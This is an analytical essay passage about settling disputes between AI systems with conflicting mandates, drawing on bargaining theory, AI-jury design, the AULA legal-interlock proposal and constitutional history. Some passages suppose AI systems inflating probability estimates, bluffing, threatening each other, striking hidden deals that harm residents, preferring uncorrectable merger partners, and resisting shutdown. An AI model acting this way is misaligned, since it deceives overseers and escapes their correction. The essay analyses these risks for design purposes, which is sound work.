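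A power grid cannot fork in this way. Augur can copy its records because they are only data, but two copies of the grid system would still share one power line.

The right to leave doesn't protect people whose neighbours' choices can still kill them. A hospital with its own generators could leave the grid, but the people in the district can't escape the outbreak. If the power stays on and the fans spread the pathogen, the infection will also reach people who wanted the power off.

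Over a longer period, people could discipline the judges by using their right to leave. Hospitals and health agencies might renew their contract with an arbitration service every year and replace it if it ruled badly. As with Hurwicz's voters, this works only if people can recognise bad rulings. The two sides would also have to agree on the service, because if only the hospitals could choose, it would have a reason to favour them.

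### Who chooses the jurors

Random selection doesn't remove the influence of whoever fills the pool. Suppose 60% of the validators in a large pool run one developer's model. That model will have a majority on 68% of juries of five, 75% of juries of eleven, and any jury made up of the whole pool. Appeals to larger juries would therefore strengthen the developer's control.

A family of similar models may not even need a majority to sway a vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined votes among 17 models, five of them from one family, that answer questions about images. On some questions, models from that family made the same error and helped outvote the best model's correct answer.

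On GenLayer, membership of the pool depends on money. A validator has to deposit at least 42,000 GEN, and only the 1,000 largest can be active. According to GenLayer, a validator's chance of selection increases with this weight:

(0.6 × own deposit + 0.4 × deposits from supporters)^0.5

The square root is there to stop large holders from dominating. It gives a validator with ten times the deposit only about 3.2 times the weight. But an operator with 420,000 GEN could get around this by dividing it among ten validators with 42,000 each. If all ten ranked among the top 1,000, together they would have about 3.2 times as much weight as a single validator holding all the tokens.

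GenLayer can change the deposits, the weights and the limit of 1,000 through its governance process, so whoever controls that process can change who sits on future juries without overturning any rulings.

For mandated systems, a government could approve the pool and require models with different training data and developers. It could also test the models together and reject any mixture in which they too often failed on the same cases. The grid system might still object that the pool contained too many models similar to the disease-control system. Lawyers in many courts can reject a few jurors without giving a reason, and the two systems could have the same right. But each would try to reject the jurors most likely to rule against it. If the pool contained only a few models that understood epidemics, the grid system could remove all of them.

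## Rules fixed in advance and bargains between the systems

Courts, referees and juries decide a dispute after it has begun. People could instead write rules months earlier and have machines apply them in milliseconds. Or the two systems could make a deal, so nobody would have to rule between them.

### Four rules for the power line

The simplest rule gives the systems mandates that don't overlap. The grid system could have sole control of switching, while the disease-control system could only advise. The written mandates would then no longer conflict, but both systems' decisions would still affect the same people. Designers could instead give the disease-control system its own switch for the laboratory's fans. This would help in the power-line case, but it wouldn't stop the trains.

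Designers could also rank the mandates, so that containing a pathogen takes priority over supplying electricity, or let either system veto a drastic action. A veto can protect only one of the two outcomes, because the power line has to be live or dead while the systems disagree. Another option is a default rule that nothing changes unless both systems agree.

The table compares each rule with the better choice. If the disease-control system's estimate of 20% is right, leaving the power on causes 170 more expected deaths than cutting it (200 − 30). If the grid system's estimate of 2% is right, cutting the power causes 10 more expected deaths than leaving it on (30 − 20).

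| Rule | Result | Extra expected deaths if 20% is right | Extra expected deaths if 2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grid system controls switching | Power stays on | 170 | 0 |
| Containment takes priority | Power goes off | 0 | 10 |
| Either system can veto a cut | Power stays on | 170 | 0 |
| Nothing changes without agreement | Power stays on | 170 | 0 |

With these numbers, cutting seems the safer default. It is better on average if the disease-control system is right in more than about one dispute in 18 (10 ÷ 180).

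But the default can change how often the requesting system is right. Suppose it is right in 20 disputes out of 100 when the grid system can refuse. If nobody can refuse, the requesting system has less reason to check its evidence before asking, and it might make 400 further requests, each with only a 2% probability of being right. It would then be right in 20 disputes out of 500, or 4%. Cutting every time would cause 4,800 extra deaths (480 × 10), while never cutting would cause 3,400 (20 × 170).

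Cutting the power also looks safe only because the blackout in the example kills few people. If the blackout killed 110, leaving the power on would kill 90 more people than cutting it if the 20% estimate were right, and 90 fewer if the 2% estimate were right. Neither default would then be safe, and designers could only guess which system would be right more often.

It also isn't always clear what counts as inaction. If a storm had already cut the power when the alarm sounded, a default of inaction would leave the power off, and the grid system would be the one requesting a drastic step.

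### How a system can describe its way to a win

A priority rule has to specify which cases it covers, so each system has a reason to describe a case in its own favor. Suppose containment measures take priority over everything except decisions to disconnect a hospital. The disease-control system will truthfully call the blackout a containment measure, and the grid system will just as truthfully call it the disconnection of a hospital.

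Lawyers have standard rules for such conflicts. A specific rule usually overrides a general one, and a later rule usually overrides an earlier one. But if the hospital clause is more specific and the containment clause is newer, these two standard rules give opposite answers, and the drafters need a further rule to rank them. Some programming languages for access rules let a prohibition override a permission. This always gives an answer, but a system trying to block something only has to find one prohibition that fits.

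A numerical trigger is clearer but easy to exploit. Suppose the disease-control system wins whenever it reports a probability of at least 10%. If its honest estimate is 5%, it expects to save a net 20 lives (50 − 30) by reporting 10% instead.

Designers could limit an AI system to five priority claims a year. The system would then have a reason to save them for the cases where it expected to do the most good, even if nobody could check its estimates. But if five real emergencies used up its claims, it would have none left for a sixth that year.

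### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* sets out a detailed design for applying rules at machine speed, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under it, a responsible person exercises judgment in advance, much as an investor sets the prices at which a computer will buy and sell shares.

An independent register links each AI system to a person or organisation that answers for it. That person or organisation signs a mandate for the system, and organisations whose systems deal with each other also sign a contract. Before a system does anything with legal consequences, software called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against these documents. It then allows the act, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to a "control plane", the service that keeps the system's legal records.

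Some clauses, such as a spending limit, are deterministic, meaning the same facts always produce the same verdict, and anyone can rerun the check later. Other clauses, such as a duty not to mislead customers, need interpretation. For those, the contract names the interpreter, which can be a person, a particular AI model or a combination.

Drafters can also pair the two kinds of clause. In the paper's example, a contract requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent" and adds a rule that it must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The rule fixes some conduct that software can check without defining a good agent, and a court can still decide later whether the agent behaved well.

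A word like "reasonable" stays in the contract, which answers the objection that nobody can turn it into code. But an agent can behave badly and still satisfy the rule paired with that word. The paper concedes that an agent could mislead customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved partners.

For the most serious acts, AULA offers a conjunction clause. Each party's interlock contributes part of a digital credential if it allows the act, and the act goes ahead only when enough parts are present. If the clause requires every part, each party has a veto.

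*Law at the Speed of AI* compares this with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's before mobilising 50 or more armoured troops, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. The exception made sense because waiting for the ruler's half could have lost a battle, but it also let anyone who could light the beacon get around the ruler's veto.

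In the power-line case, AULA would apply the rules its drafters had chosen. It would immediately deny the cut if a clause prohibited disconnecting hospitals, and immediately allow it if a clause accepted a signed alarm from the laboratory as sufficient grounds. If the drafters had foreseen neither situation, the interlock would escalate or forward the dispute, and someone would have ten minutes to decide it.

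If the two systems' records are on different control planes, their contract has to name which one decides forwarded disputes. The paper leaves open whether this should be one side's control plane or a third, and acknowledges that a control plane run by either party would not be neutral. So AULA still has an arbiter for cases that the rules don't settle, and the parties can disagree about who it should be.

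### What has been built and tested

AULA's creators are running a supercomputer simulation to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but they have not published any results. They also have not yet written the formal proofs that their strongest claims need, or the full specification of the protocol that agents would use to prove their authority to outsiders. They invite governments and companies to discuss the technology in commercial confidence, so they may have a financial interest in its success.

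The closest evidence comes from simpler software, the Flinders Harness, built by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino. It puts fixed rules between a language model and people who ask it for public-sector advice. It checks the model's sources and citations, and it declines risky questions or refers them to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the harness improved all four models in a test with about 12,600 scored responses. With an earlier version, the gap between the models' highest and lowest refusal rates shrank from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points.

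Fixed rules outside a model can therefore make quite different models behave more alike, which is encouraging for AULA. But the harness handled only single questions and answers. One government also set all the rules, so the test included no conflict between mandates.

### Bargaining from a fallback

When the rules don't cover a case, the systems may still be able to settle it themselves. What each side gets if they make no deal is called the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point:

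(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is the value of the deal to each side and *d* is the value of having no deal. Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions: no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other; sides in identical positions gain equally; the units each side uses to measure its gains don't affect the choice of deal; and removing deals that the sides would not have chosen doesn't change it either.

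Suppose the two systems can divide 100 units of emergency battery power. Without a deal, the grid system keeps 40 units, the disease-control system gets none, and the other 60 go unused. If the disease-control system gets *x* units in a deal, the product of their gains is *x*(60 − *x*), which is largest, at 900, when *x* is 30. The grid system therefore gets 70. An equal split would give a product of 500 (50 × 10). The grid system gets more because it would do better without a deal.

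The systems can't divide the power line, and if they make no deal the power stays on, as the grid system prefers. The grid system will agree to a cut only if it gets something in return. Suppose the disease-control system can offer mobile generators, which would save the same number of lives whether the grid system used them in later outages or the disease-control system kept them. The disease-control system expects the cut to save 170 lives, so it would give up generators that would save up to 170. The grid system expects the cut to cause 10 deaths, so it would accept generators that would save more than 10. Under Nash's solution, the disease-control system hands over generators that would save 90 lives, halfway between the two limits, and each side is 80 lives better off by its own estimate.

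The public gains nothing from moving the generators from one use to another. The cut saves a net 170 lives if the 20% estimate is right and loses a net 10 if the 2% estimate is right. The bargain doesn't help anyone find out which estimate is right, and an overconfident system would offer more to get its way.

### Bluffs and threats

The disease-control system could lower the price by understating its estimate of the probability. If it claimed 5%, the cut would seem to save only 20 lives, and the price would fall from 90 to 15. It would instead have a reason to exaggerate the danger if an arbiter were deciding.

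The grid system would likewise exaggerate the cost of a blackout. If both sides bluff too much, they may fail to agree, even though any price between 10 and 170 would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile for the other, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made without an outside subsidy. AI systems might avoid this problem if they could inspect each other's estimates, but they would need to know the estimates were genuine.

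Bargaining also rewards threats. Suppose the disease-control system could get 20 units of battery power without a deal, while the grid system would keep 40. They would share the remaining 40 equally, ending with 40 and 60. The grid system then threatens to block the other system's supply if there is no deal, even though this would cost it 5 units. If the threat is believable, the disagreement point becomes 0 and 35, and the deal becomes 32.5 and 67.5. The grid system gains 7.5 units without having to carry out the threat.

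Systems that expect to bargain therefore have a reason to acquire ways of hurting each other. Designers could forbid threats, but they would need a way to distinguish threats from warnings. If the grid system reports that it may be unable to supply the disease-control system's data centre during a blackout, the message could be either.

### Merging two goals into one

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares cooperation between AI systems to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but find it harder to get everyone in the larger company to serve its interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could create a third system to act for both.

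The new system's goal could be a weighted sum of the old ones:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

*U* measures how well the outcome serves each original system's goals, and *w* is that system's weight. The economist John Harsanyi showed that maximising a sum like this with fixed weights is efficient when both sides have the same beliefs.

But the disease-control and grid systems have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can then leave both sides worse off than necessary. In its example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, so an equal split gives each 20. If they agree to give the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30). Both prefer this agreement, which is in effect a bet, to the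 equal split, and no fixed weights would produce it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) states that an efficient joint system must use each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that side's goals. It must also shift weight towards the side whose beliefs better predicted the system's later observations.

Suppose a merged system starts with equal weights for the disease-control and grid systems, then learns that the pathogen escaped. It multiplies the disease-control system's weight by 0.20 and the grid system's by 0.02, so the disease-control system's share rises to 91%. If it learns instead that there was no release, it multiplies the weights by 0.80 and 0.98, and that share falls to 45%. Both sides can accept this rule in advance because each expects its own forecasts to do better. But Critch and Russell assume that each side knows the other's beliefs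 and doesn't want to change its own in response, so their result doesn't cover systems that bluff.

A merger may also be technically difficult. The forum post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* argues that AI systems may have no explicit goals to combine, and compares reading another system's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Two systems could try training a joint successor instead, but neither could easily check the successor's goals.

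For the people who divided authority, a successful merger could be worse than a failed one. One system would control both the power supply and the response to epidemics, and no independent system would be left to object. After one confirmed release, the disease-control system's goals could have 91% of the weight in the next decision. The systems might also prefer partners that people can't correct, because a partner whose goals people can rewrite is less certain to keep to the terms of the merger.

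### Deals at other people's expense

The systems can harm outsiders without merging. Nash's product includes only the parties' gains, so if a deal gives each of two systems 10 units of what it wants and leaves the district's residents 50 units worse off, the product is 100, compared with zero for no deal. Even rivals can make such deals. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, competing European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state was represented.

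If the residents were a third party to the bargain, they could refuse any deal that left them worse off than no deal. But someone would have to bargain for them, understand the proposals and keep up with the systems. Designers could instead restrict what the systems may trade, for example by allowing them to trade generators but not promises to keep quiet about each other's breaches. Someone would still have to detect forbidden deals, which the systems would have good reason to hide.

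### Final offers and lotteries

If the systems can't agree, they could bring in an arbiter with very little discretion. In final-offer arbitration, each side makes one proposal and the arbiter must choose one of the two without changing it. Major League Baseball settles salary disputes this way. The method discourages extreme demands because an extreme offer is likely to lose, whereas an arbiter who usually splits the difference encourages them.

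Suppose the arbiter will choose whichever offer is closer to what it considers the disease-control system's fair share of the 100 battery units. The systems know only that this figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. Each does best by proposing the end of the range that favors it, so the disease-control system offers 60 and the other system offers 40. If they knew the figure was between 49 and 51, they would offer 51 and 49, and the arbiter's choice would hardly matter.

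If the only possible offers are to cut the power or leave it on, the arbiter faces the same decision as before. The method helps more when each side can improve its offer. For example, the disease-control system might propose a shorter blackout, and the grid system might offer to stop the trains. The arbiter would still have to understand both proposals well enough to compare them.

A lottery needs no arbiter, and it can limit the expected harm from a bad default. If the blackout would kill 110 people, either default could lead to 90 extra deaths, while a coin toss would lead to 45 on average whichever estimate was right. With the original 30 deaths, the best lottery would give cutting the power a 17 in 18 chance and lead to about 9.4 extra deaths on average under either estimate. That is barely better than always cutting the power, which could lead to 10 extra deaths, so a lottery helps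 most when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

But a system that loses the toss may ask for another. With three attempts, its chance of winning at least once rises from 50% to 87.5%. The rules would have to forbid a second toss in the same dispute, and someone would have to decide whether a new alarm had started a new dispute.

### Interpretation and enforcement

Even a lottery can depend on a judge's decision. In 2017, an election for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates was tied only because three judges decided to count a ballot on which the voter had marked both candidates. Officials then drew the winner's name from a bowl, and his party kept its majority.

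Rules fixed in advance lead to another form of the jurisdiction regress, in which the systems dispute which rule applies instead of which arbiter. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that any action can agree with a rule under some interpretation. A second rule about how to interpret the first doesn't solve this, because people can interpret the second rule in different ways too.

Code stops the argument for the moment, because the breaker either opens or stays closed. The dispute then moves to the facts the code receives, such as whether a signed alarm came from a working sensor, and to the people who wrote the code. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents. But people can argue about a draft for months and correct it between emergencies, which is an advantage over having to find and persuade a judge within ten minutes, as long as the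 first mistake is survivable.

Systems can bargain without choosing a judge, but they still have to keep the bargain. If the grid system cuts the power now in return for generators next week, the disease-control system may not deliver them, because it already has what it wanted. If the disease-control system hands over the generators first, the grid system might leave the power on.

A lottery has the same weakness if the loser can still fight. Suppose one system would have a 90% chance of winning a struggle for control of the grid, and both agree to a lottery with the same odds to avoid the damage. If the stronger system loses the lottery and nobody can enforce the result, it can fight anyway, with a 90% chance of winning. The weaker system would then have to win both the lottery and the fight, which cuts its chance of ending up in control from 10% to 1%, so it would have done better to refuse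 the lottery. A deal between the systems is worth making only if somebody can enforce it or each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

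## Order without a final judge

A rule is self-enforcing if each party does best by following it when the others do. Some philosophers and economists think whole legal systems rest on such rules. If they are right, the chain of arbiters above the power-line dispute can end in a practice the parties share rather than in another arbiter.

### Hart's rule of recognition

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worked out this idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing against the 19th-century jurist John Austin. Much like Hobbes, Austin defined law as the commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey and who obeys nobody. Hart imagines that such a king, Rex, dies and his son takes the throne. Nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, but his first order is already law because people accept a rule about who succeeds. The king's authority therefore comes from a rule that Austin's theory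 cannot account for.

Hart calls the most basic rule of this kind the rule of recognition, which officials use to identify what counts as law. His example starts with an Oxfordshire by-law. The by-law is valid because the county council made it under a minister's order, the order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid because British courts treat whatever Parliament enacts as law. Hart thinks the question of validity doesn't apply to this last rule. It exists only in the sense that judges and officials follow it and criticise anyone who departs from it. He compares it to the metre bar in Paris, which people once used to check other lengths but couldn't check against anything else.

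A practice has no powers to abuse, so it needs no judge above it. But it can collapse if enough officials stop following it.

Hart also explains how a judge can be final without being above the rules. If players agree that the scorer's rulings are final, even a mistaken ruling stands. But the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule, and the players can still see that the ruling was wrong. If the scorer awarded goals on a whim and everyone accepted it, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

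### Hampton, Kavka and Lloyd

Jean Hampton used a similar idea against Hobbes in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) and later essays. Hobbes lets subjects resist to save their lives, so in her view they never fully give up their own judgement. A ruler stays in power only while enough people find it worthwhile to keep obeying. Their obedience is a convention, a little like driving on the same side of the road. Democracies add rules for changing the ruler, such as elections, so people can withdraw their obedience without a war.

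Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), questioned whether divided branches of government would fight as Hobbes expected. The branches have the same reason to fear a civil war as everyone else, so they will often compromise. Hobbes's logic also has a gap. Even if every dispute needs someone to settle it, the same body doesn't have to settle them all, just as every student can have a tutor without all sharing the same one.

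The philosopher S. A. Lloyd discusses the regress in *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government*, a chapter of *Sovereignty and the New Executive Authority* (Finkelstein and Skerker, 2018). Lloyd argues that a complex government such as that of the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma if it is "determinately rule-governed". For example, if a president vetoes a bill and two thirds of each house vote to override it, the bill becomes law without a higher authority having to rule on which side prevailed.

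Lloyd adds that the power to enforce must go with the authority to decide. In the power-line case, a rule that gave the decision to the disease-control system but left the grid system in control of the switches would fail this condition.

A Hobbesian can reply that the whole arrangement is still a sovereign. *The Elusive Sovereign*, a handout on the University of Toronto's law site, defends a view like this. It borrows Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university. But this sovereign doesn't help anyone who wants a single ruler, because no one part can act as the whole.

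### Rules need interpreters

Hobbes objected that rules can't replace a judge, because someone has to interpret them. He wrote in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* that "all laws, written and unwritten, have need of interpretation", and that a crafty interpreter can become the legislator. Even the veto rule in the US Constitution needed interpretation, because it doesn't specify whether an override takes two thirds of all the members of a house or two thirds of those present. The Supreme Court decided in 1919 that it takes two thirds of those present.

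Hart accepts part of this. He thinks rules have a clear core and an uncertain edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but people may disagree about roller skates. In clear cases, people apply the rule the same way without consulting anyone. Wittgenstein gave a similar answer to his own puzzle about rules. He thought there has to be a way of following a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that it shows in what people do.

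This is a reason to write important rules for AI systems so that most cases fall in the core. Nearly every case under "any measure necessary" falls at the edge, while most cases under "never operate a switch assigned to another system" fall in the core. Someone could still ask whether tricking the other system into operating the switch counts.

Hart concedes that a court sometimes rules on its own powers when no existing rule gives the answer. If everyone goes along with the ruling, the court has that authority from then on, or as he writes, "all that succeeds is success". His account doesn't explain why powerful parties would go along with a ruling they dislike.

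### Weingast's game

Lawyers often say that courts make presidents and armies obey a constitution. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, objects that this only raises the question of why presidents and armies listen to courts. He concludes that a constitution must in some sense enforce itself, whether or not it has judges.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler first decides whether to violate their rights. Each group then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to accept the violation or challenge it. If both challenge it, the violation fails and the ruler loses power. If only one does, the ruler stays in power.

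Here is a version with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each group has 8 units if the ruler respects its rights. A violation takes 3 from each, and a challenge costs the challenger 1 whether or not it works. After a violation, the groups end up with the following (A's units first):

| | B accepts | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 5, 5 | 5, 4 |
| A challenges | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

Both groups accept the violation if each expects the other to accept it, and both challenge it if each expects a challenge. A ruler who foresees a joint challenge won't attempt the violation. With these numbers, A should challenge whenever it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. The groups have to react to the same events, but they don't have to be brave or public-spirited. If A regards a new tax as a breach and B cares only about arrests, the ruler can impose the tax safely.

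A constitution can help by giving both groups the same list of breaches. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general. They describe law as a shared scheme for classifying conduct as wrongful, which lets ordinary people coordinate punishments such as refusing to deal with an offender. In their model, this works only if the institution that states the scheme has features including openness, clarity and stability. That institution still has a special role, but it only announces what counts as wrongful and depends on everyone else to act. They admit that they don't yet know how to build legal order where none exists.

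The game gets harder if the ruler can favour one side. If the ruler takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B, then B has 9 if it accepts and only 7 if it joins a successful challenge. B will accept, and A can't win alone.

B might still defend A if the game repeats and B expects to need A's help later. If B doesn't help A today, it gains 2 but may lose 3 in every later round, when the ruler turns on B and A doesn't help. If *δ* is the value of the next round relative to this one, B should help when 2 ≤ 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 0.4. A group that doesn't expect to need the other's help doesn't have this reason to defend it.

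### Trade judges with no power to compel

Unlike Weingast's game, where everybody can see what the ruler did, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) studies a case where almost nobody can see what others did. Its model draws on medieval merchants, who traded with strangers from distant places and could leave before anyone discovered that the goods were bad.

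In each trade, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns *α*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, both earn nothing. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows how a new partner has behaved before. Left to themselves, all of them cheat. A judge with no police can change this as follows:

1. Before a trade, each trader can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
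2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid for the check in step 1 can appeal to the judge at a cost of *C*.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim *J*.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse. Paying costs *f*(*J*), which is at least *J* because moving wealth may waste some of it.
6. The judge records any refusal permanently, and from then on nobody trades honestly with that person.

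A cheat who pays can go on trading, which is worth 1 − *Q* a round after the fee. With *δ* again standing for the value of the next round relative to this one, that future is worth (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The cheat pays only if *f*(*J*) is no larger than that. To deter cheating in the first place, *f*(*J*) must be at least *α* − 1, the extra profit from cheating. And a victim will appeal only if *J* is at least *C*. Together these give the condition for honest trade:

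(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)]

With *Q* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.8, the future is worth 3.2. If *α* is 3, any judgment that costs the cheat between 2 and 3.2 will work, as long as appeals are cheap enough. If *α* is 5, cheating brings an extra 4, so a judgment large enough to deter it would cost the cheat more than the future is worth, and the cheat wouldn't pay.

Steps 1 and 3 are cleverly linked so that everybody checks their partner's record out of self-interest. Checking protects future traders, and people tend to neglect work that mainly helps others. But only traders who check can appeal, so partners can safely cheat those who don't.

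### When the judge wants a bribe

That version assumes an honest judge who always finds the truth. Strulovici's theorem on corrupt monitors does not settle the case of perfect detection. Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge threaten an honest trader with a false record unless the trader pays.

Their solution relies on what everyone expects. Traders believe that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later round, so an honest trader refuses, skips one trade and comes back. The judge gets no bribe and loses a fee. This holds if

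*α* ≤ *Q* + (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which is a simpler way of writing Milgrom and colleagues' condition. Honest trade alone needs only *α* ≤ 1 + (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so resisting extortion is harder by exactly 1 − *Q*, the profit from one round. In the example above, an honest judge can support trade up to an *α* of 4.2, but the traders can resist a corrupt one only up to 3.4. Between the two, a trader would rather pay a small bribe, cheat the next partner and give up trading for good.

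The paper lists three sample sets of numbers for which the honest system works, and all three fail the stricter test. In one, *α* is 7, but the limit for resisting extortion is about 6.3. The honest system therefore works under a wider range of conditions than the corruption-proof one. Readers who look only at the samples could miss this.

In a worse form of bribery, a trader who has cheated could pay the judge to hide the record and then share the profit from cheating again. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult problem and leave it unsolved.

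In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the evidence on the fairs that inspired the model. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could fine people, confiscate goods and jail debtors, so the fairs don't show that reputation works without force.

The Champagne fairs combined competing courts with the threat of exclusion, a mixture that might suit AI systems better. Merchants could choose among the courts of the counts, the towns and the church, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition encouraged fair judgments. Beyond the counts' borders, the fair wardens could threaten exclusion. When a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant on his way to the fairs in the 1280s, the wardens threatened to ban all people of Artois from attending.

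### Two courts that both claim the last word

The European Union has functioned for decades without an agreed final judge. The EU Court of Justice holds that only it can declare an act of an EU institution invalid. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that the EU has only the powers its member states gave it, and that the court itself can check whether the EU has exceeded them. In Hart's terms, the two courts use different rules of recognition, which lead to the same result in nearly every case.

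In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), eventually more than €2 trillion of them. German citizens complained that this went beyond monetary policy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in December 2018, but the German court disagreed in 2020.

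On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. By seven votes to one, it found that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by reviewing the programme so loosely that its reasoning was incomprehensible. The German court ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part within three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects. Three days later, the Court of Justice replied that it alone could rule on the legality of EU acts.

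The Bundesbank now had two masters, as Hobbes would have predicted. But the European Central Bank discussed the side effects at its June meeting and let the Bundesbank pass documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament said it was satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In 2021 the Karlsruhe court rejected a request to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repeat.

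Neither court withdrew its claim. The officials in between found a course of action that both courts could accept, for different reasons, so nobody had to decide which court was supreme. Everyone also had a lot to lose from a real break and had three months to avoid one.

The truce had a drawback. It left open who had the last word, and anyone could use that opening, including parties with worse motives. Poland's prime minister praised the German judgment in 2020, while his government was in its own fight with the EU over judges. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went much further and declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution.

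### Moscow, 1993

Russia's constitution in 1993 was a much-amended Soviet text. It declared a separation of powers but let the parliament (formally the Congress of People's Deputies) take up any question. President Boris Yeltsin and the parliament had been fighting over economic reform and a new constitution for more than a year. In April, a majority of voters had expressed confidence in him.

On 21 September Yeltsin dissolved the parliament by decree. The constitution forbade this and provided that a president who tried it would lose his powers at once. The Constitutional Court ruled against him that night by nine votes to four. The parliament then swore in the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, as president, leaving Russia with two men who claimed the office.

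The rules were fairly clear in this case, and a court had applied them within hours. The ruling didn't settle the dispute because the people who could have acted on it disagreed about whether they should still obey the old constitution. Officials cut off the parliament building's electricity and telephones. On 3 October armed supporters of the parliament attacked the mayor's office and a television centre. The army hesitated, and the defence minister reportedly asked Yeltsin for a written order. On 4 October tanks shelled the building. The official death toll was 147. Yeltsin suspended the Constitutional Court three days later, and in December voters approved a new constitution with a much stronger president.

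A judge in Karlsruhe or Luxembourg who lost the EU dispute would have remained a judge, but the loser in Moscow stood to lose office and possibly his freedom. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes this as Weingast's "limit condition", under which people who feel that a government threatens their property or safety will often support action outside the constitution. An AI system with goals of its own might react the same way if losing a dispute meant permanent shutdown.

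Two cases can't show how often such standoffs end well. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. Even the American one is a mixed example, because it had a very large exception. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, find that it was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery.

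### Who would notice a breach by an AI system

Some breaches by AI systems would be easy to see. If the disease-control system broke into the breaker controls and cut the power, every system in the district would detect the outage, and signed records could show whose command caused it. The other systems could then respond together. A false estimate would be harder to detect. If the disease-control system estimated 2% but reported 20%, the other systems would see only the reported number. They could not respond together unless someone they all trusted had inspected the system and published the result.

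A register like the trade judge's could do that without any power to compel anyone. It would list unpaid judgments, and other systems would refuse to deal with anyone on the list. If many independent parties kept copies, a bribed registrar would find it harder to delete an entry, though it could still fail to add one.

None of this would settle the power-line case in time. The power would stay on, and the argument about whether the grid system should have agreed would come later. If the grid system turned out to be wrong, it might owe the disease-control system generators or votes in a future dispute. The families of the dead might find this inadequate. A self-enforcing order mainly serves to stop disputes from turning into seizures of control.

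### Who could refuse to cooperate

A boycott works only if its members can do without the party they are boycotting. Merchants in the model can wait for the next partner, but nobody can boycott the only electricity supplier for long. The threat to boycott the grid system would be believable only if another operator were ready to take over the grid.

A boycott also works only if its target cares about future trade. In the trade model with *Q* = 0.2, staying in good standing is worth 3.2 if *δ* is 0.8 but only 0.8 if *δ* is 0.5. Developers often replace their models within a year. A system that expects to be gone next month, and doesn't care about its successor, has very little to lose by breaking the rules now.

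Human rulers have usually faced a further limit, because they need other people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that publicly known rights laws strengthen this limit. An official can more easily refuse an unlawful order if other officials are likely to refuse too, and a law that everybody knows makes their refusal easier to predict. The Russian defence minister showed this kind of doubt when he asked for a written order.

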